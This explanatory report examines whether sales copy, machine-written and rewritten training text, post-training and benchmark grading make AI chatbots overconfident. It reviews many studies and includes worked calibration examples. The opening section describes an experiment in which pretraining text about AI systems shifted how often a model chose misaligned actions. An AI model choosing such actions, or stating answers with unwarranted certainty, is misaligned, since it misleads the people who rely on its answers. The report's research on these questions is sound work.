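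The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary mix. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise exaggeration from sales copy might be easier to train not to exaggerate. This is speculation, but it shows why more undesirable text in pretraining doesn't always produce a worse assistant.

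The experiment makes the marketing hypothesis more plausible because it showed that about 1% of training tokens can change a model's general behaviour and that ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily erase the change. Commercial text could easily exceed 1% of a lightly filtered crawl. However, the added text was far more targeted than marketing would be, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every matching question.

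The larger difference is that the documents described how AI systems act, and the test then asked the model to act as an AI system, whereas an advert for a steel bottle describes a bottle. Such adverts contain no AI character to imitate, so they would make an assistant overconfident only if the model carried over the seller's way of writing. Adverts for AI products may be an exception, because thousands of pages promising that an AI assistant gives "instant, accurate answers" might teach a model that assistants don't express doubt. Researchers could test this with the same design by adding documents about assistants that either admit uncertainty or never do, then measuring calibration.

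Timing also mattered. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished assistant chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% when they spread ten times as much of this text over all of pretraining. If the same holds for confidence, promotional pages would matter most in the smaller, more selective collections that developers use near the end of pretraining.

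These results come from one training run per condition, and the tests were simple choices between two actions. The added documents about aligned AI also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the models' confidence in factual answers matched their accuracy.

### Labelling sources instead of deleting them

If promotional text harms calibration, developers could label it instead of removing it. A model could then learn a bottle's capacity from the maker's page and still treat the maker's praise as a seller's claim.

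Experiments on stored knowledge suggest that labelling training text can have a large effect. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, measures how much artificial knowledge a model retains when its training data also contains junk. In one experiment, junk reduced the amount by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when a special token preceded all the useful text. The token worked much like writing "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned during training, without being told, that the labelled text was worth remembering.

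Repeating the useful text more often also helped, but even ten times as much exposure didn't fully make up for the junk. Measured against a model that had seen the useful knowledge only 100 times, without junk, the loss fell to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures, 1.5 with 600 and 1.3 with 1,000.

The junk leaves a model with less knowledge, which needn't make it overconfident. A false claim about a product such as a bottle is also a different problem from junk that takes up room, because the model may store the claim very well. The experiment therefore shows that labels help a model store the right information, but it doesn't test whether they help it distinguish true claims from false ones.

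*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, applies source labels to real training text. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web address in front of its text for most of pretraining, then leaves the addresses out for the last part so that the finished model also works without them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve performance or reduce harmful output.

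That last result suggests that a developer could try to reduce overclaiming by putting an encyclopedia's web address in front of a user's question as a label, so that the model answers less like a shop's website. Whether the answer would be better calibrated is unknown. An encyclopedia's style is also confident, so the model might state its guess about the bottle in a more authoritative tone. Gao and colleagues also didn't study how labels interact with post-training, which the assistants people use always go through.

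Training a model with source labels can make it worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels on text from artificial grammars, where researchers know the hidden structure behind each text. When the prompt was short, models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring that structure. With longer prompts, they did about as well as models trained without labels. Many questions to a chatbot are short and carry no label. If the result applies to natural language, training with labels could weaken the ability that would keep a seller's tone out of an ordinary answer.

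A web address is also an unreliable guide to who wrote the text. Waight and colleagues searched a large Chinese-language training collection for text that overlapped with state-coordinated news and found more than 3.1 million matching documents. Only 12% came from known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other parts of the web.

Marketing claims may spread in the same way through retailers, affiliate sites and blogs. In the earlier example with 800 marketing pages and 200 reviews, a model that can't tell them apart gives "dent-proof" a probability of 0.90 instead of the accurate 0.40. Suppose that addresses identify 12% of the marketing pages and that the model treats the other 704 as reviews. In a review-like setting, the probability becomes

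$$q = \frac{704 + 0.5 \times 200}{704 + 200} \approx 0.89.$$

Labels this incomplete would remove only one of the 50 percentage points of overconfidence. This is a pessimistic illustration, because the 12% comes from political news and a model can also recognise some marketing from its wording. But the rapid growth of AI-written text on rarely linked sites makes the problem worse, because a model can't learn much about a site's reliability from an address it sees on only a few pages.

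Labels for a page's purpose would be more promising. The commercial-bias labels that Idahl and colleagues developed could mark a sales pitch even on a site that looks independent. But they would still depend on a model to detect disguised advertising, and even correct labels may not be enough, since Mayne and colleagues found that models can treat claims as true even when they are flagged as false. Source labels are worth testing, but there isn't yet evidence that they reduce overconfidence.

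### The experiments side by side

The two studies that measured calibration changed the text used for fine-tuning, while those that changed pretraining text measured something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Model size | What they measured | Calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Human-written or machine-written instruction examples | 7 billion parameters | ECE and accuracy | Yes |
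| Du and colleagues | Share of unchecked machine-written task examples, 0% to 50% | 410 million to 12 billion | Accuracy, ECE and variety of output | Yes |
| Myntti and colleagues | Type of web text, including adverts | 1.71 billion | Accuracy on nine benchmarks | No |
| Xing and colleagues | Share of popular or exaggerated posts, 0% to 100% | 0.5 to 8 billion | Reasoning, use of long texts, safety and personality scores | No |
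| Waight and colleagues | Type and number of Chinese documents, including scripted news | 13 billion | Favourability towards the Chinese government | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI behaviour, with about 1% added or most of it removed | 6.9 billion | Choice of misaligned actions, personality and general ability | No |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Junk text and a label on useful text | Various small models | Amount of knowledge stored | No |
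| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | Web addresses in front of documents | Various | Training speed, task performance and harmful output | No |
| *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* | Labels on text from artificial grammars | Small models | Ability to infer hidden structure | No |

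## What repeated training on machine-written text does to confidence

A model can learn a false claim about a steel bottle whether a person or a program wrote it, but machine-written text could do more damage in three ways. Text generators usually favour likely words, which narrows the range of answers in the next model's training data. The next model can also copy the errors and the certainty of the model that generated that data. And a seller can use a text generator to publish one claim in thousands of wordings, which makes a single source look like many separate ones.

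### How sampling sharpens an answer

Many programs adjust a language model's token probabilities with a setting called *temperature* before picking each token. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Below 1, likely tokens become even more likely.

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30, and a publisher generates pages at a temperature of 0.7. If $p$ is the probability of the leading answer and $T$ the temperature, the leading answer's share of the published text, $p'$, follows from

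$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the answer, so the rule divides the log-odds by the temperature. Here the log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Dividing by the temperature of 0.7 gives 1.21, which corresponds to a share of 0.77. A successor that learns only from this text and matches its frequencies assigns the leading answer a probability of 0.77. The answer's share then rises again in the text the successor generates.

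| Round | Trained only on the previous model's text | Half the text keeps the original 0.70 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| After many rounds | Close to 1 | 0.78 |

If the first model was calibrated, the leading answers it gives 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. After three rounds of training without original text, the model is 92% confident in those answers but still right 70% of the time, because the answers themselves haven't changed. An accuracy test therefore wouldn't detect the overconfidence. Keeping half of the original text limits the overconfidence to about 8 percentage points but doesn't remove it.

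The example leaves out the many models and settings that publishers use and don't disclose. At a temperature of 1, for instance, there would be no sharpening. Temperature also acts on tokens rather than whole answers, so its effect on an answer depends on how many ways the answer can be worded. The biggest omission for marketing text is that the seller often puts the claim in the prompt. If the maker of the Tarn writes in the prompt that the steel doesn't dent, the probability the model would otherwise give that claim hardly matters. Sharpening affects the details that the prompt doesn't supply, such as the general advice in a buying guide.

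### Model collapse and the data that prevents it

Text can lose variety by chance even at a temperature of 1. Suppose one in ten statements about a new bottle mentions dents, and a model writes 20 statements, each with the same one-in-ten chance of mentioning them. The chance that none of the 20 mentions dents is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those statements would not learn about the dents, and neither would models trained only on its text.

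After enough rounds of training on machine-written text, only one answer to each question remains. If a calibrated model starts out 90% confident in its leading answers, and chance alone determines which answers remain, the leading ones remain 90% of the time. The remaining answers are then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but the model is 100% confident in them.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) treat this loss through finite samples as the main cause of *model collapse*. They define collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data with its output. Rare content disappears first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data. To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text, had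 it continue the passages, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

Two features of this experiment limit how far its results apply to the web. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the method itself caused some of the narrowing. They also discarded the original data in the version where performance fell more. When they kept a random 10% of it in each round, performance fell only slightly.

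*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, found that models did not collapse when synthetic text accumulated alongside the real text instead of replacing it. The researchers always sampled with some randomness, and left open what happens if models generate text deterministically. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated data still end up worse than models trained on real data alone.

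The web as a whole accumulates text, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of its eligible pages still contain no AI-generated text. This protects some topics more than others. People have written about the date of a famous battle for decades, but no pages about a bottle launched in 2026 predate language models. Text about new products could therefore come close to the conditions under which models collapse, even if the web overall does not.

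Research on pretraining with mixed data has since produced conflicting results. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving further. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found no such degradation in one round of large-scale pretraining when the synthetic text was rephrased web pages, but textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those in the collapse literature.

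The result for rephrased text is also mildly reassuring about calibration. The study tracked cross-entropy loss on held-out text. This loss penalises overconfidence, so it should have risen if the model had become overconfident in general. But overconfidence about a few products would barely change an average over all kinds of text.

### Five rounds of self-training

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. After each round, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not among the 3,000.

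The original model was already far too confident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%, so anything that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore rescaled its probabilities until it was roughly calibrated, and applied the same rescaling to the later models.

Accuracy barely moved over the five rounds, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence ended up 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. As in the temperature example, confidence rose and accuracy didn't. Accuracy also fell from 87% to 80% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident.

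The cause was different, however. Sumit and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 1, and they show that self-training under ideal conditions shouldn't sharpen a model at all. If a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on exact samples $y$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average push on its parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

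Training on a sampled answer makes the model more likely to give that answer, but on average these changes cancel out. Chance can still shift the model either way, as in the example of the 20 statements.

Their standard set-up departed from the ideal in two ways. It used *top-p sampling*, which kept just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a combined probability of 95%. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, both are kept, but at 96% and 4% the second is dropped. The most likely token reached 95% on its own at 73% of the steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds, so the narrowing reinforced itself. The set-up also trained the model on every answer twice, which pulled it towards that one answer.

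The researchers changed one element at a time to separate the causes, and tracked *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. The table gives the average share of entropy that each round preserved, and how far confidence exceeded accuracy at the end.

| Training text in each round | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All of the model's answers, twice each | 80% | +4.9 |
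| The same, without top-p sampling (one run) | 86% | +2.6 |
| All answers, once each | 94% | −1.7 |
| All answers, once each, without top-p sampling (one run) | 100% | −7.3 |
| A random half of the answers, twice each | 88% | −0.3 |
| The half the model was surest of, twice each (one run) | 83% | +4.6 |
| Half the model's answers, half reference answers, twice each | 131% | −19.0 |

Repeated training caused most of the sharpening, and top-p sampling caused the rest. Pretraining on a web crawl involves less repetition, because it passes over most pages only a few times. But if many paraphrases of one claim act like extra passes over it, heavily promoted claims would be the most prone to sharpening.

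How the training text is selected could also matter. In the only run that tested selection, training on the answers the model was most confident in made it more overconfident than training on a random half did. Some developers filter web pages by how well a language model predicts their text, which might have a similar effect.

Replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers made it 19 points underconfident, whereas keeping half of the original text in the temperature example left the model about 8 points overconfident. Correct answers often contradict what the model would have written, so training on them probably lowers its confidence. Human-written adverts don't supply correct answers in this way, so ordinary web text may not have the same effect.

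The study covers one small model, short answers and a single set of test questions, and it contains no marketing text. It also casts doubt on the claim by Du and colleagues that calibration gets worse before accuracy does. Sumit and colleagues tested the same idea in three runs. Only one run supported it, the other two were inconclusive, and accuracy did not deteriorate in any of them.

### Copied errors and copied certainty

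When one model is trained on another's text, the confidence it learns depends on how the first model chose its answers. The model that gave 0.6 to 1904 and 0.3 to 1906 as the year of Harwick's first tram line could write a thousand pages by sampling from these probabilities. About 600 pages would then give 1904 and 300 would give 1906. Even if each page sounds certain, a successor that matches these frequencies also gives the two years probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.3. If the first model always picks the likeliest answer instead, all thousand pages give 1904, and the successor learns a probability near 1 for that year. In both cases, the successor learns to state the year without a hedge.

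Most models that write web text are assistants, not base models, and post-training often makes answer probabilities less calibrated. An assistant might give 1904 a probability of 0.9 and put it on 900 of the pages. The next base model would then learn this overconfidence in pretraining, before any post-training of its own. This is plausible, but no known experiment has traced overconfidence from one model's post-training into another model's pretraining.

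In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether five models add certainty when they rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They asked the models for a paraphrase, a version for a newspaper, or a simpler version for patients. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. People often disagree about this, but the judging model matched the average of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator did.

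Between 38% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty, although the task gave the models no reason to. Up to 75% of the newspaper versions did. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology reports. Human-written news about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, so journalistic convention doesn't fully explain the changes in the newspaper versions, although the journalists worked under different conditions.

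When the models always picked the most likely token, they distorted certainty more, mostly by increasing it. Here, narrower word choice and copied certainty reinforce each other. When asked to preserve the level of certainty, the models raised it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in around 40% of the rewrites.

Repeated rewriting matters for product claims, which often pass from a maker to a shop and then to an affiliate site. When the models paraphrased their own output five times, most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round. In radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Nobody has tested which pattern sales copy follows, and it may contain fewer hedges to lose than a radiology report.

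Added certainty is sometimes justified, because some hedged claims are true. Some models may instead make claims less certain. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines models that retreat from claims when they rewrite a text, and checks whether those claims were supported or overstated. A model that retreated only from overstated claims would improve sales copy.

### One claim in many wordings

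Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose a review site that is right 70% of the time reports that a bottle doesn't dent. A reader with no other information should be 70% confident. If five equally reliable sites test the bottle independently and agree, the odds are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which justifies 99% confidence. If four of the five reports are machine-written paraphrases of the first, the reader should still be 70% confident.

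The pretraining loss doesn't distinguish these two cases, because the five pages make the same claim whether or not anyone tested the bottle. Deduplication would catch four exact copies but not four paraphrases. A single operator can also produce a huge amount of text, like the one behind the 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts.

Pages written by different AI models are not fully independent either. Different companies train their models on overlapping web crawls, so two models may repeat the same mistake about a product even if neither was trained on the other's output.

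Human sellers also repeat themselves, and newspapers have long printed versions of the same press release. Fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues show that training a model on many machine-written documents can give it a false belief, but no known study has compared pretraining on paraphrases of one source with pretraining on the same number of independent sources.

### Rewriting the web on purpose

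Developers now use models to produce many paraphrases of web pages. They need fresh training text because good pages are scarce and training on the same page more than about four times brings diminishing returns. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 are among those who report using this approach or benefiting from it. The same paper lists product pages among the three most common styles of web text, so the rewritten pages will often contain sales copy.

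For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from the lowest quality tier in the style of Wikipedia. The model rewrote pages from the top tier in five forms: Wikipedia-style text, a shorter passage, extracted knowledge, a list of facts, and questions and answers. The 451 billion tokens of top-tier text produced about 1.5 trillion tokens of rewrites. Since Idahl and colleagues found marketing in the top tier, some promotional claims probably entered the dataset in six versions, including the original.

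The instructions would remove much of the Tarn's sales language. One is to disregard content without useful facts, which should get rid of the "cheerful companion" and the "finest bottle". But another is to preserve factual details, and the model has no way to check them. An encyclopedic version might read, "The Tarn is a steel bottle that keeps drinks hot for 12 hours and does not dent." The question-and-answer version might include "Does the steel dent?" with "no" as the correct answer.

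A model that recognises sales pages can discount their claims, but such a rewrite can make this harder because the claim no longer looks like part of a sales page. Mohri and colleagues describe such text, which is false but seems high-quality, as potentially harmful even to large models.

No direct evidence shows how often this happens. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the originals. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised a model's average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0%, but scores fell slightly on some of them, which the researchers suggest may be a sign that rewriting introduced misinformation.

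In a related process for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA translated pages from nine languages into English, scored them with the same classifiers, and rephrased the highest-scoring ones. After training had begun, the company found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages, including adverts. Some of those adverts may therefore have been rephrased.

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B identify the purpose of each page and then write an improved version. The Tarn page is meant to sell a bottle, so its improved version could be a more persuasive advert. The researchers kept only the 10% of rewrites that most resembled helpful answers, which would exclude an obvious advert but perhaps not a seller's buying guide. About 82% of the text they added came from pages that the usual quality classifier would have removed.

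In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) instead trained a small model to rewrite text faithfully. The model preserved 95% of the key points in the originals and omitted far fewer than models that were only given a prompt. This is an advantage when the page is reliable, but the false claim on the Tarn page would most likely survive along with the true one.

### Why the source of synthetic text matters

All of these rewriting methods improved benchmark accuracy when developers mixed the rewritten text with ordinary web text. Nguyen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models averaged 0.362 when trained on filtered web text alone, 0.317 on rewritten text alone, and 0.364 on an equal mix of the two. None of these projects reported calibration, so the accuracy gains don't show that synthetic text leaves calibration unharmed.

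Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in the earlier example, but their model was rewriting source text, so the low temperature narrowed the wording more than the range of answers. A model that rewrites a page giving 1906 as the year of Harwick's first tram line will mostly write 1906, even if it would have answered 1904 by itself. A model that writes a page from scratch has no source to take the year from. This difference may help explain why rephrased text did better than textbook-style text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*.

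Developers also choose which model writes curated text, which sources it uses, the sampling temperature and the text's share of the training mix, and they can keep the originals. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* recommends that they use well-calibrated models to generate training data. Developers can't require this of a shop that fills its website with product guides. The shop picks the model and the instructions, profits if the text exaggerates, and doesn't mark it as synthetic.

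When a developer's model rewrites a page that another model wrote for a seller, the page's claims could gain certainty twice, first when the page is written and again when it is rewritten for training. Researchers could already test the second step with the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC, which keeps each original passage next to its questions. They could pick out the commercial passages and use a method like that of Belem and colleagues to compare how certain each claim sounds in the passage and in the answer.

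## Other sources of overconfidence: post-training and web search

Marketing text in the pretraining data is one possible cause of a chatbot's overconfidence. Post-training can also make a model overconfident, and a model with web search may repeat overconfident claims from a sales page it read just before answering. To judge how much marketing text in the crawl could contribute, we need to know how overconfident current models are and how much of that comes from these other causes.

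### How well calibrated current models are

Models from 2026 range from slightly underconfident to badly overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

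The main measure was the Brier score (lower is better), on which a model that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

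GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. Differences in training data can't explain this, because the underlying model was the same. But part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy, since the Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a clearer case of overconfidence in a question-answering test for AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test.

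Calibration results also depend on how researchers ask for confidence. The confidence figures that Meyer and colleagues collected along with trivia answers were well calibrated, but two other methods gave different results on the same questions.

| Expected calibration error (ECE) | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Number given in a separate request afterwards | 0.13 | 0.07 |
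| Share of three further answers that agree | 0.06 | 0.14 |

DeepSeek Flash's calibration error of 0.13 came mostly from underconfidence: its average confidence was 78%, but its accuracy was 91%. Agreement between repeated answers did not always mean the answer was correct. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight.

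Faulty answer keys can also make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic scoring had marked four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 as wrong. The test had so few real errors that these scoring mistakes were enough to distort the result.

On harder tasks, a model's confidence can be informative without being calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, then attempt 87 of them. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. This figure depends only on how the estimates rank the conjectures, so it would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high.

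### What hedges tell the reader

Verbal confidence is a less reliable guide to what a model "knows". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. If three of ten further answers contradict "I think Harwick's first tram line opened in 1904", the internal confidence is 0.7. The confidence level that "I think" stands for is the average over all the sentences in which the model uses the phrase.

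Depending on the model, these averages differed from the internal confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. Models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but mainly because the ranking included sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something about a model's internal confidence from whether it hedges, but little from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably".

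This method compares a model's wording with its consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared wording with accuracy in seven older models. It used the accuracy of answers containing a phrase to predict the accuracy of new answers containing the same phrase. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 when the new answers came from the same dataset and 0.18 when they came from a different one. The accuracy associated with a phrase therefore varied between datasets. This would fit a model that copies phrases from text, but it doesn't show whether the model learned them from web pages or in post-training.

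### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. In a comparison that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice options closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning might make a model overconfident because always giving the most likely answer scores best. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Harwick's first tram line opened in 1904 and a 30% chance that it opened in 1906, and a right answer scores one point. A model that samples its answers in those proportions scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while a model that always answers 1904 scores 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of 1904 towards 1, whereas the pretraining loss would keep it at 0.7 if web pages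 gave the two years in those proportions.

More recently, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured ECE on medical exam questions for versions of Llama-3.1-8B at successive stages of post-training.

| Post-training so far | ECE |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 0.15 |
| Example conversations and preference pairs | 0.25 |
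| The same, plus rewards for answers a program can check | 0.25 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier base model of the same size, had an ECE of 0.09 on this test. If the Llama-3.1 base model had a similar ECE, most of the finished assistant's calibration error arose after pretraining. The error increased most during training on preference pairs, in which the model learns to favour the answer people preferred. Training with rewards for checkable answers added almost no error, so the pressure in the tram example was not the main cause here.

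### Using the base model to correct the assistant

Luo and colleagues use the better calibration of base models to correct assistants without needing an answer key. They give both versions the same questions and look for a temperature $\tau$ that brings the assistant's probabilities close to the base model's. When there are two options, the temperature divides the log-odds of the assistant's answer. If the assistant gives that answer a probability of 0.90 and the base model gives it 0.75, then

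$$\tau = \frac{\ln(0.90/0.10)}{\ln(0.75/0.25)} = \frac{2.20}{1.10} = 2.$$

In practice, the method fits one temperature to many questions.

Luo and colleagues fit the temperature using only questions on which the base model and the assistant choose the same answer, because the other questions would distort it. Suppose a question has two options and the base model gives the assistant's answer a probability of 0.30. No temperature can lower the assistant's probability for its preferred answer below 0.50, so the best fit for that question is an infinite temperature. A few such questions can make the assistant underconfident on all the others.

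They tested the method on questions from 57 academic and professional subjects and compared it with ordinary temperature scaling, which, unlike their method, needs the correct answers.

| Average ECE | Uncorrected | Corrected with the base model | Corrected with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
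| Llama-3-70B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The base model can even come from another company. Using the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B as a guide reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.21 to 0.07.

These results suggest that the crawl does not cause most of the overconfidence that standard tests find in assistants. The base model learned from the same web pages, including the adverts, and is better calibrated on the same questions. The results are much weaker evidence about product claims, because exam questions rarely concern claims that come mainly from sellers. If marketing had led a base model to give "dent-proof" a probability of 0.90 when 0.40 was accurate, an assistant corrected to match the base model would still have the 50-point error.

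*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, that models may inherit overconfidence from human writing. Five older models overestimated their accuracy on yes-or-no reasoning questions by 20% to 60%. People were far less overconfident on a sample of the same questions. They expected to get 70% right and got 66%.

Imitating people's private judgements would therefore not make a model so overconfident, but imitating what they publish might, because writers often leave out their doubts. Sun and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so their results can't separate the influence of human text from that of post-training.

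### Why human feedback discourages hedges

Preference training often uses a *reward model*, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer and then scores the assistant's answers. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the assistant learns to stop hedging.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against hedging in an openly available reward model. They had it score different openings for an answer to a question about a country's capital. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and openings that hedged, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86.

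They then counted boosters and hedges in the human preference data behind the reward model.

| Share of texts that contain | Preferred texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The differences are small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with boosters. Even raters who cared only about accuracy would then reject hedged answers more often.

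The same study found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained on human feedback used more boosters than hedges. A GPT-3 version fine-tuned only on example responses still used more hedges. This suggests that the change came with human feedback, at least in these older models.

If the reward model's preference for plain statements is typical, human feedback could remove the tone of marketing text but keep its claims. It would discourage an assistant from calling the Tarn's steel "proven" or "definitely" dent-proof, but not from saying plainly that it doesn't dent. Readers may trust the plain statement just as much. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people were willing to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters.

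Reward models can also rate answers higher for stating high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers and had reward models compare identical answers with high and low scores. The models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer was one that people had rejected. On a common-sense test, assistants trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, whereas earlier versions of the same assistants gave a wider range of scores.

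The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which human feedback made answer probabilities less calibrated but stated confidence better calibrated. Researchers who say that post-training harms calibration therefore have to specify which kind of confidence they mean.

### Boosters in instruction data

Models may learn to sound certain from example conversations, before any training on human feedback. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges and boosters in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes 2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the counts are weak evidence of an overconfident tone.

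OpenHermes 2.5, one of these post-training datasets, also supplies some of the examples of good text used to train DCLM's quality classifier, which scores web pages by their vocabulary. The dataset's tone could therefore affect which web pages are used for pretraining as well as how assistants write. Whether boosters raise a page's score is untested.

### Tests that reward guessing

The way developers grade models can also encourage models to answer when they should admit that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale and may give "I don't know" partial credit.

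If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing every time earns about 100 points, whereas always answering "I don't know" earns none. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess, even though about 900 of its answers will be wrong.

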